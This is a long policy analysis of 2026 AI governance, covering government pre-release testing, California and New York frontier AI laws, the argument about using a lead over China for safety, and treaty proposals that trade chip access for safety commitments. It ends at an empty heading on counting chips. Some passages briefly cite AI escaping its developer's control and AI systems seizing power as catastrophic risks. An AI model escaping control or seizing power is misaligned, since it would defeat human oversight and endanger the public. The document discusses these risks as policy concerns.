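The most useful result of 2026 is probably that leading labs now expect to show their most capable models to the government before release. Testers with early access may find a dangerous ability while the lab can still add safeguards. Trump's executive order encouraged early access, and the action against Anthropic made refusal look risky. However, no federal test in 2026 is publicly known to have stopped a catastrophe, and such a case would be hard to recognize.

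By the government's account, the Fable shutdown had a real security purpose, but its only measurable improvement was a better filter for a technique that may not have been very dangerous. The Pentagon's designation was a means of military control over suppliers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted the odd result that the government had deemed Anthropic too dangerous for its own use and Anthropic's models too dangerous for foreigners. A company facing both actions might reasonably wonder whether better safety work would have prevented either one.

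Federal reviewers also concentrated on hacking because Mythos had frightened them. Under the executive order's test, a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing a biological virus might not count as a covered frontier model. Labs can still let CAISI examine such a model, but the order gives them no particular reason to.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

The main binding American rules on catastrophic AI risk come from states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, through means such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control.

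Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing these risks and report on each new frontier model. They must also submit risk summaries to the state for models they use internally. This matters because a lab may run its most capable model for months before anyone outside sees it. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

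New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. An earlier version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, but the governor and legislature dropped that provision.

So neither state can stop a release just because a model is dangerous. The laws require companies to write down what they intend to do and penalize them for lying about it. They apply in practice nationwide, as federal rules do worldwide, because no leading lab is likely to keep a separate safety plan for each jurisdiction.

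California's SB 53 may already define frontier models too narrowly. It uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 FLOP, so it misses most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026. California's technology department can recommend changes to the definition, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to override state AI laws, mostly because they think dozens of different rules would slow companies down. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to identify objectionable state laws and the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states. The order also called for federal legislation to preempt, or override, state rules, according to the law firm Morrison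 Foerster (2025).

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration needs a court or Congress to agree. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete steps the administration took. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Commerce Department was supposed to look for state laws that violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. SB 53 could be a target, because it relies almost entirely on disclosure.

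Executive Order 14409 did not mention preemption, and at the end of September 2026 Congress was still at an impasse over it. Whether preemption would increase catastrophic risk would depend on what replaced the state laws. A federal law with mandatory tests and access to classified information could do things that California can't. If Congress blocked the state laws and replaced them with only voluntary promises, a lab could stop reporting the risks of its internal models without breaking any American law.

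## The argument that a lead over China makes room for domestic safety rules

A common objection to binding U.S. safety rules is that if American labs slow down, Chinese labs will overtake them and build the dangerous models anyway, beyond the reach of U.S. law. American officials raised this objection in June 2026, when Anthropic proposed a coordinated global slowdown in frontier development, according to Washinmura's *Anthropic Calls for Global Pause on Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026).

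The usual reply is that chip controls can create a lead, and that the United States can use part of it to work on safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in an interview with ChinaTalk soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. He called the objection "absolutely correct." Two evenly matched countries would both keep advancing AI, he said, because the economic and military rewards are so large. But a country with a two-year lead could spend six months making its own models safe and still be ahead. It could get that lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, and speeding up leaves less time to be careful. Amodei admitted that the plan might be futile.

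### How long a lead lasts

Whether this works depends on how quickly a slowdown uses up the lead. Call the lead L, measured in months of frontier progress at the normal American pace. Let p be the months of such progress that a country makes in one calendar month, so that 1 is full speed and 0.5 is half speed. If the United States moves more slowly than its rival, the number of calendar months before the rival catches up is

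L / (p_rival − p_US)

If the United States has a nine-month lead and slows to half speed while China runs at full speed, the lead lasts 9 / (1 − 0.5) = 18 months. If chip controls hold China to 0.8 of full speed, the lead lasts 9 / (0.8 − 0.5) = 30 months.

| U.S. speed | Lead lasts, rival at full speed | Lead lasts, rival at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete pause) | 9 months | 11 months |
| 0.5 | 18 months | 30 months |
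| 0.7 | 30 months | 90 months |
| 0.8 | 45 months | Indefinitely |

If the rival keeps going at full speed, a gentler slowdown lasts longer but gives researchers no more time for safety work. A nine-month pause gives them nine extra months, and so does eighteen months at half speed, since it produces nine months of progress. If the rival is slowed to 80 percent of full speed, the half-speed slowdown gives them 15 extra months, and the United States could keep up a slowdown of 20 percent or less indefinitely.

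Many safety rules would barely slow research. If the government takes 30 days to test a model before release, customers wait a month, but the lab can keep training the next model. Reporting rules would slow research even less, and requiring labs to protect model weights better could lengthen the lead by preventing theft. The objection about China is therefore much stronger against a pause or a cap on training than against the testing and reporting rules that Congress has failed to pass.

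Copying is the most important factor the formula leaves out. The formula treats the rival's speed as independent of American speed, but Chinese labs learn from published American research and train on the answers of American models (distillation). If half of a rival's progress came from copying, cutting American speed to 0.5 would cut the rival's to 0.75, and a nine-month lead would last 36 months instead of 18. But theft would weaken the argument, because a spy who stole the weights of the best American model would immediately erase the lead in that model, however few chips China had.

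The formula also assumes that every month of progress is worth the same. Semafor reports that Anthropic says its Claude models now write 80 percent of its code and propose research directions. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, models six months apart could differ much more than they do now, and slowing down would mean giving up more progress.

### How large the lead is

Most recent measurements put Chinese models between four and nine months behind American ones. To estimate the gap, testers usually give both countries' models the same tasks, then find how long ago the best American model did as well as the best Chinese one does now. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute compared that model and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with older closed models, whose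 developers keep the weights private.

| Measurement | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and best American | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | Leading Chinese open-weight and best closed | 4 to 7 months |

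CAISI borrowed its method from exam scoring. It gave each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumed that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. After fitting these scores to results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, CAISI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, each with a margin of error of 28. Every 200-point increase in ability triples the odds of success. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

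The choice of tasks affects the estimated gap more than the margin of error does. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied at 96 percent on one math competition, but on a set of difficult hacking challenges GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro only 32 percent. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model was about two months behind. CAISI's eight-month figure deserves more trust because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that no developer could have trained on.

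Converting a score gap into months adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by 8 index points since January 2026, and put the lag at four months. But it also found that the frontier has advanced by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. A lag counted from release dates can change a lot when one big model comes out early or late.

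Assessments of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, differ widely on how close China is to the United States. K3 beat the best American models in a test of website coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, declared that China had caught up, as Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Government testers found it significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was six months behind overall, and at least four.

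By September, Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026). In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months and linked it to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. All these figures could understate the lead, because they are mostly based on models that the public can use. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Tang Jie, co-founder of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), has warned that the gap may be widening, since American companies keep their strongest models private.

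None of these measurements shows Chinese labs progressing at only 0.8 times the American rate over a sustained period, which would widen the gap by 2.4 months every year. According to The Decoder, the gap measured by the British institute shrank from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months, so the open-weight models it tested have been improving slightly faster than the frontier. If the rival moves at 1.1 times the normal American rate and the lead is seven months, American labs working at half speed would lose the lead in about a year. The nine-month estimate could be an early sign that the gap is growing again, but one estimate isn't enough to tell.

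### How much of the lead comes from chip controls

Chinese labs are short of computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in a single year as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, notes that Chinese executives name compute as a main constraint and blame export controls for the shortage. One executive called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge."

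But Chinese labs are also short of money. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed their lack of compute to both export controls and limited capital. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Even without export controls, most Chinese startups could not have bought as many chips as their American competitors. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because a company that can't get enough chips also has trouble serving paying customers.

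Epoch AI's measurements of the gap start in 2023, after the first big chip controls in October 2022, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison. Smuggling and overseas rentals have also weakened the controls throughout. The controls' effect could still be larger than the present gap, since China might be ahead without them. Anthropic thinks that without the controls, China would have had everything it needed to match or overtake American AI.

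Some critics think the controls have backfired. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the limits on chip sales may just as easily have pushed Chinese developers to innovate as held them back. Anthropic replies that finding more efficient methods takes compute, because researchers have to run many experiments. Both could be right, since a lab with few chips has a strong reason to economize but would probably do better still with the same methods and more chips. The controls have probably added to the American lead, but nobody has a credible estimate of how many months of it they account for.

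### Plans A to D

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, sorts strategies for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, into four plans. In a guest post on the group's blog, Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, defines them as follows:

- Plan A is an international agreement, mainly between the United States and China, to slow development under rules that each side can check.
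- Plan B is to "burn the lead." Without a strong agreement, the U.S. government helps build a lead of at least a year, then spends it using AI systems to research how to keep AI under control.
- Plan C leaves the race to companies, with a leading lab that is somewhat worried about safety and tries to get far enough ahead to slow down later.
- Plan D is a race in which the leading lab isn't worried, and only a handful of its employees work on the danger.

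Plan B is the closest to Amodei's argument, but it also includes sabotaging foreign projects that won't cooperate. Marsh thinks it is much better than C or D but considerably more dangerous than A. He thinks the risk that AI systems or a small group of people seize power is about half as high under Plan A as under Plan B.

His main worry about Plan B is how the race would end. The United States could try to gain a decisive military advantage and impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems that it doesn't fully trust. China might see either coming and escalate toward war. The two countries could also negotiate later, with more at stake and more chips to keep track of. A lead of a year or two only postpones this problem unless researchers solve the AI safety problem in that time.

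Marsh is unsure whether export controls help, and opinions at the AI Futures Project differ. If the United States wants a deal and China is stalling, a larger American lead makes racing less attractive to China and may get it to negotiate. But the same lead gives the United States more reason to refuse if China wants a deal and the United States doesn't.

### Whether the controls fuel the race

The controls could make the race worse by convincing Chinese leaders that the United States intends to keep their country permanently behind. They might then spend more on AI and treat any American safety proposal as a trick. Marsh warns that measures to improve America's position can deepen a security dilemma, in which each country's attempt to protect itself makes the other feel less safe.

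Anthropic argues that a larger American lead over China would make room for safety rules. In a close race, it says, companies would skip safety measures to release models sooner, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also thinks China would be more willing to engage on safety if the American lead were large. It wants Washington to tighten export controls and stop distillation, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, calls these views dogma and accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence. Anthropic also stands to gain commercially if its Chinese competitors fall behind.

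It is unclear whether the 2022 controls affected Chinese spending or mistrust. The controls didn't start the competition, because Beijing began its big chip subsidies years earlier, and Amodei expects both countries to race by default. Anthropic's claim about engagement is also weakly supported, since a country that is far behind may refuse limits that would keep it behind.

### What U.S. labs and officials have done with the lead

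The best example of a lab using its lead for safety is Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the company gave the model only to selected partners, so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic says the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had been about to release an equally capable model for anyone to download, holding Mythos back would have achieved much less. But Anthropic delayed only the wide release, and about two months later it put Fable 5 on general sale.

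No leading American lab is publicly known to have slowed its research because it was comfortably ahead of China. Anthropic said in June that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to TechCentral.ie. More than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei, have since asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that Anthropic's call was genuine. He told Scientific American that Amodei wants to go "full speed ahead" and that Elon Musk would never slow down, whatever China did (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

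The remark about Musk points to a gap in the argument. A lead over China doesn't help a lab whose closest competitor is in the same city. Amodei observed in 2025 that a law could bind all American companies at once, which no company can do by restraining itself. By June 2026 he was arguing for such a law. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists export controls among earlier measures that "are not enough."

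Officials have mostly treated the lead as something to keep. *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, which is typical of this view, warns against giving up the lead but has no plan for using it for safety. Axios reported that policymakers took comfort from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. They did not use that margin to pass a binding rule. Only weeks after CAISI measured a lead of about eight months, officials warned that a slowdown could help China, so in that case at least, having a lead did not weaken the objection.

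American labs lost some time to the shutdown of Fable 5 that June, but less than the dates suggest. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) notes that Kimi K3 appeared 15 days after Fable 5 returned. Training a model of that size takes far longer than 15 days, so Moonshot must have started well before the shutdown. American labs could also keep developing their next models while Fable 5 was unavailable.

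The administration has also been willing to give up some of the lead for money, by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. According to eWeek, Beijing has urged some companies to pause their purchases and use Chinese chips, which may limit the effect. Any H200s that reach Chinese labs will help them move faster, leaving the United States less time to spend on safety.

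## Proposals to trade access to chips for safety commitments

A lead over China does little about a dangerous model trained in a third country. Several researchers have therefore proposed an agreement between governments that trades access to advanced chips for safety commitments. Each member promises to enforce safety rules on the AI developers in its territory. In return, it can buy the chips and is assured that other members' developers face the same rules. States that stay out can't buy the chips. A member that breaks the agreement can't buy more, but it keeps the ones it has unless the agreement provides for removing them.

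The U.S. government already makes a similar trade on a small scale through the Validated End User program, created in 2007. The program lets approved buyers, at first in China, receive certain controlled goods without a license for each shipment if they accept monitoring and limits on use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests applying the same approach to AI safety. The existing program approves individual buyers, whereas most proposals for AI would admit or exclude whole countries.

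### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, takes his title from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which laid the ground for international rules on nuclear energy. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to form the core of a group that most other states could join. Members would make three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes.
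- They would share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer members.
- They would stop nonmembers from undercutting the arrangement, mainly by denying them chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models.

Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. If a model had none, members could each regulate it as they liked. If the tests found a serious danger, common rules would determine whether and how the developer could release it. O'Keefe leaves the content of those rules open, because nobody yet knows how to solve all the safety problems.

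A central organization would write the standards, and members would put them into national law. The organization's inspectors, other members and their intelligence services would look for violations. The group could expel a state that broke the rules, cutting it off from frontier chips and software.

The shared benefits might include cheap access to models, reserved computing power, technical training or cash. O'Keefe warns that a state could accept chips and model weights, then leave and keep them. Reserved computing power in another member's data center would be safer than a gift of chips because the host could end the service, but a state that wants its own AI industry would value that access less.

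### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes AI versions of two nuclear institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets standards for civilian nuclear programs and inspects them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) places restrictions on nuclear exports to states that don't accept those inspections.

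In Belfield's version, an International AI Agency would set safety standards, check whether countries meet them and promote access to AI. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would promise not to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. To comply, a government would eventually have to make its developers assess the risks of large training runs in advance, protect their model weights and pass independent tests before release. The export limits would apply to fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips, so they would not affect phones or cars.

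Belfield thinks the threat would work because a country needs a steady supply of new chips to stay near the frontier. He also thinks the chip-producing countries would want to enforce the agreement because, once they had regulated their own companies, they would not want to supply a "compute haven" that attracted developers by having no rules, as tax havens attract money. That is plausible for dangers that all the producing countries take seriously, but a Dutch or Taiwanese government that thought a risk was small would have little reason to give up sales.

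He would build the system in stages, starting with a registry of advanced chips based on reports from as few as six companies, then adding custody records, random audits and security features on the chips themselves. Access would depend on safety rules only after these steps were in place. Governments could take the early steps just to prevent smuggling, before agreeing on anything about safety, but they could also stop there without adding the safety rules.

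Belfield expects the United States and its allies to start without China. He argues that this would be less hostile than the export controls of the time, which offered China no way to regain access to chips. Since January 2026, Chinese buyers have had a way to get some advanced chips, including the H200, without accepting any rules on model safety. Washington would have to withdraw that access before it could offer those chips in exchange for safety commitments.

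### Certified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organization that would certify countries rather than companies, based on whether they had adequate safety laws and could enforce them. Its sample standard requires licenses for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, for the companies that train large models, and for data centers with more than 1,000 advanced chips. These data centers would have to turn away unlicensed developers.

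National regulators would inspect their own companies, so fewer foreigners would see trade secrets. A country that couldn't afford its own experts could ask the organization to do the technical monitoring.

Certified countries could refuse to export chips to uncertified countries and could ban imports of products made using those countries' AI. In the strongest version, a country would have to write both restrictions into its law to keep its certificate. International punishments often fail because each government would rather leave the burden to others, but under this design a government would have to change its law to avoid punishing a violator.

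These proposals are partly modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. That suggests governments will change their laws to keep access to foreign markets, though better laws aren't proof that money laundering has fallen.

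The import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell from a car part which AI model helped design it, and a foreign company can sell software without shipping anything. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid the rules by moving a dangerous project to its defense ministry.

### An agreement to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting frontier development, possibly for decades, whereas the other three proposals would let it continue under rules. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods.

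The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the computing power DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written permission. Smaller runs would need no approval. Developers could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

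Within 120 days, members would have to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed. A developer could therefore do a small training run in secret, but a run large enough to be banned would be impractical on a single undeclared cluster. The draft also bans research into better training methods, because it keeps reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

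The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. Normally, members could buy AI chips and nonmembers could not. The United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines, even to a member, because a state might join, build a chip industry and then leave. A withdrawing state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

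If a country kept pursuing superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centers. This design is the only one of the four that directly addresses a country that already has enough chips. It is also the most dangerous, because attacking a nuclear-armed country's data center could start a war.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such a treaty and that the United States would give up its lead. An agreement run by the United States and China looked no closer in mid-2026, when Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the two countries as moving apart.

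### How the designs differ

| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | Certified countries | Superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core members | The U.S. and democratic allies | The U.S. and allied chip producers | A group of like-minded states, then as many as possible | The U.S. and China, then as many as possible |
| What members promise | Safety rules, shared benefits and export limits | To meet the AI agency's standards | To enforce certified national rules | To stop large training runs and some research |
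| What members get | Chips, models and aid | Chips, and help using AI | Chips and access to members' markets | Chips for permitted uses, and evidence that rivals have stopped |
| Penalty for cheating | Expulsion, loss of chips and software | Loss of new chips | Loss of chips and export markets | Sanctions, then possibly force |
| Part played by U.S. control of supply | Essential, along with the allies' | Essential, along with the allies' | Important, but market access also counts | Not enough without China's cooperation |

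All four proposals are vulnerable to a state that joins, buys as many chips as it can and then breaks its promises. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that shared export controls are hard to protect against this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes also cutting violators off from chip design software and from updates to the software built into their chips. Without updates, existing chips would become less secure and less useful over time, but they could still finish a training run already under way.

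### One state's choice

Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that might resent such conditions. They could turn to Chinese suppliers instead. According to CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), Huawei and Alibaba already market packages that combine Huawei chips, cloud services and trained models.

Suppose a Gulf state has set aside $20 billion for the chips in a large data center. With American chips, the center would produce computing worth $30 billion over its life. With Chinese chips, the same money would buy only a fraction q of that computing. The fraction depends on the chips' speed, price and software quality, and on how many China can spare. These numbers are illustrative.

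Staying out is worth 30q billion dollars to the state. It gains by joining if the safety rules cost it less than

30 × (1 − q) billion dollars

That cost includes inspections, delays, lost customers and any profitable work the rules forbid. The last column of the table adds an import ban like the one Trager and colleagues propose, on the assumption that the ban would cost an outsider a third of its revenue.

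| Chinese chips deliver (q) | Value of staying out | Most the rules can cost before the state stays out | The same, with an import ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | $7.5 billion | $22.5 billion | $25 billion |
| 50 percent | $15 billion | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| 75 percent | $22.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $15 billion |
| 90 percent | $27 billion | $3 billion | $12 billion |
| 100 percent | $30 billion | Nothing | $10 billion |

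If testing and reporting cost the state $1 billion, it should join even when Chinese chips are 90 percent as good. If a ban on training large models cost it $10 billion, it should stay out once Chinese chips are more than about 67 percent as good. Better Chinese chips would therefore undermine demanding rules long before they undermined mild ones. With the import ban, the state would accept the $10 billion cost until Chinese chips were just as good, because it would still want customers in member countries.

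The state also has to trust its supplier. If it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Washington will cut it off halfway through the center's life over an unrelated dispute, the value of American chips to it falls from $30 billion to $27 billion. At q = 90 percent, that $3 billion loss eliminates the advantage of joining.

The state might also try to run ordinary work on American chips and risky projects on Huawei's. Certifying the whole country would cover both kinds of work, because the national rules would apply to every data center, whatever chips it used.

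China could remove the outside option by joining the agreement and refusing to supply nonmembers. In the example, q would then fall to zero. O'Keefe proposes a core group of democracies, but he writes that Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened" if China succeeds in building an independent chip industry and does not join. As Chinese chips improve, China's membership becomes more important to an agreement, and China can ask for more in return.

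### The comparison with the nuclear treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a bargain of this general kind can last. It took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. States without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognized nuclear powers promise to work toward disarmament and not to help other states get nuclear weapons.

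Scher and colleagues write that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. It did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, or North Korea, which left and tested a bomb in 2006. Nobody can say exactly how many countries would have nuclear weapons without the treaty. Some of those that gave up on building them, such as South Korea, also had American military protection, which none of the AI proposals includes.

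In some ways chips should be easier to control than nuclear technology. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of equipment covered by the main nuclear export control group has 6 to 59. A country relying on old chips also falls behind within a few years, whereas enriched uranium stays usable indefinitely. But chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium, so cutting off a country hurts its hospitals and businesses as well as its AI labs. A thief can also copy model weights, which is impossible with uranium.

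The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is weakest on inspections. The NPT requires them only in states without nuclear weapons, because its main purpose is to keep more states from acquiring them. An AI treaty that copied this rule would require inspections in countries like Brazil but not in the United States or China, where the most capable AI models are developed.

Trager and colleagues also point out that the nuclear powers all wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, whereas the major powers disagree much more about AI rules. The major powers do share an interest in preventing a global catastrophe and in keeping small groups from using AI to threaten them, so an agreement limited to those dangers has a better chance.

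Whether the NPT's record is encouraging for an AI treaty depends on the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. The world has survived four more nuclear powers than the NPT allows. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a full nuclear war, and by that standard an AI treaty with four failures would be useless. If the danger is that careless developers help terrorists make a virus, a treaty that most countries obey would still reduce it. The nuclear system also took a long time to build. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its model inspection agreement came only in the early 1970s, whereas AI models change a great deal in a single year.

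### Whether a few rich states would decide

The four proposals would give a handful of countries the power to decide who may develop advanced AI. Belfield expects critics to call his plan arrogant and unfair because it divides the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not. Critics have said the same of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government in India or Nigeria could reasonably ask why it should need foreign approval to do what American companies did without any.

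One reply is that certification would apply the same rules to every country, so an Indian company could train a frontier model if India met the standard required of the United States. Trager and colleagues would reserve places on the governing board for countries with leading AI industries, as the IAEA does for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and would include other countries as well. The reserved places would help keep powerful countries participating, but would also give them more say over the standard. A smaller group of allies could agree faster, though Trager and colleagues expect it to have less legitimacy and poorer compliance among non-members.

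Of these proposals, the agreement to stop superintelligence has the most equal ban, since nobody could train a model above the limit, including the United States and China. But it divides control over the treaty least equally, because those two countries could amend it without any other member's consent. Existing models would also stay in use, so a halt would preserve the advantage of the mostly American and Chinese companies that own the best ones.

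Another reply is to compensate the countries that give something up. O'Keefe wants recipient states to help design the agreement from the start and to say what they need. He concedes that many poorer countries think the IAEA's programs delivered less than they promised, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation* warns instead that the United States might share its best technology and get little back. It suggests inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they are not close allies. This makes strategic sense, but a country with no prospect of making its own chips would have very little to bargain with.

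Some smaller countries want common rules as well as a share of the benefits. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister thinks it is too late to ask for a pause but wants institutions that can set safeguards and standards. A convention open to every UN member would be more legitimate than a club of chip producers. But governments could enforce it by withholding chips only if the few countries that make them cooperated.

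### Whether the bargain can bind the United States

The United States could not currently meet the sample standard that Trager and colleagues propose, because no federal law requires a license to train or release a frontier model. It would have trouble presenting its terms as common rules if it demanded licensing in a country such as the United Arab Emirates while accepting voluntary commitments from American developers.

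Passing a law would be the most convincing first step. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents. Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the treaty banning chemical weapons, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States joined the agreement to protect the ozone layer. A later Congress could repeal such a law, but a president alone could not. A treaty alone is less secure because presidents have withdrawn from arms control treaties without a vote in Congress.

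Foreign governments would also want evidence that American labs were obeying the law. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can limit frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check. If the auditors found a violation, other countries would still need a way to respond.

Allies could in theory respond by withholding lithography machines, processors or memory. But Belfield, discussing a different dispute between the United States and its allies, points out that East Asian allies depend on American protection against China. They are therefore very unlikely to cut off the United States because an American lab failed to run a safety test.

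China would have more freedom to act under the agreement to stop superintelligence. Its inspectors could refuse to approve medium-sized training runs on American soil. If China suspected an undeclared American site, a special inspection would need the council's unanimous approval, so the United States could veto it. China could still use its own intelligence services and threaten sabotage or force. Each country would comply mainly because it feared the other's response, and the United States could break the agreement if it no longer feared China's.

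So far, the Trump administration has considered trading chip access for things other than safety commitments. Early in 2026, officials debated requiring foreign countries to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees before they could import 200,000 or more chips, according to the Reuters journalists Alper and Nellis. The administration withdrew the proposal before issuing it, according to Fudan University. The government's program to promote American AI abroad could work against safety conditions. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* lists "dissuading burdensome foreign regulation" among the diplomatic support the program may offer.

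A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 would tie chip exports to the importing country's laws. It would stop the construction of new AI data centers in the United States until Congress passed protections for workers, the environment and the public. According to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, it would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without such protections. Those conditions go far beyond catastrophic risk, so a country with strict rules on dangerous models could still lose access to chips because of its labor laws.

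## Tracking and monitoring chips to verify an agreement

A government has little reason to limit its own AI developers if a rival can secretly ignore the same limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) argues that states may therefore refuse any limits unless they can check that others are keeping to them. A group that trades chips for safety commitments also needs to check compliance, because it can only punish cheating it knows about.

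Inspectors would have to confirm that the computing a country declares follows the rules and that the country isn't doing any large-scale computing in secret. A country that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weaker, so thorough inspections of known data centers accomplish little if a hidden one is easy to build.

Control of chip production helps mostly with the second job. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from a few factories, so governments with influence over those factories can count the chips as they leave. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored building, inspectors only have to search a country for hidden chips once, when it joins the agreement. As a last resort, members could halt production at any factory whose output they couldn't track.

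### Counting the chips

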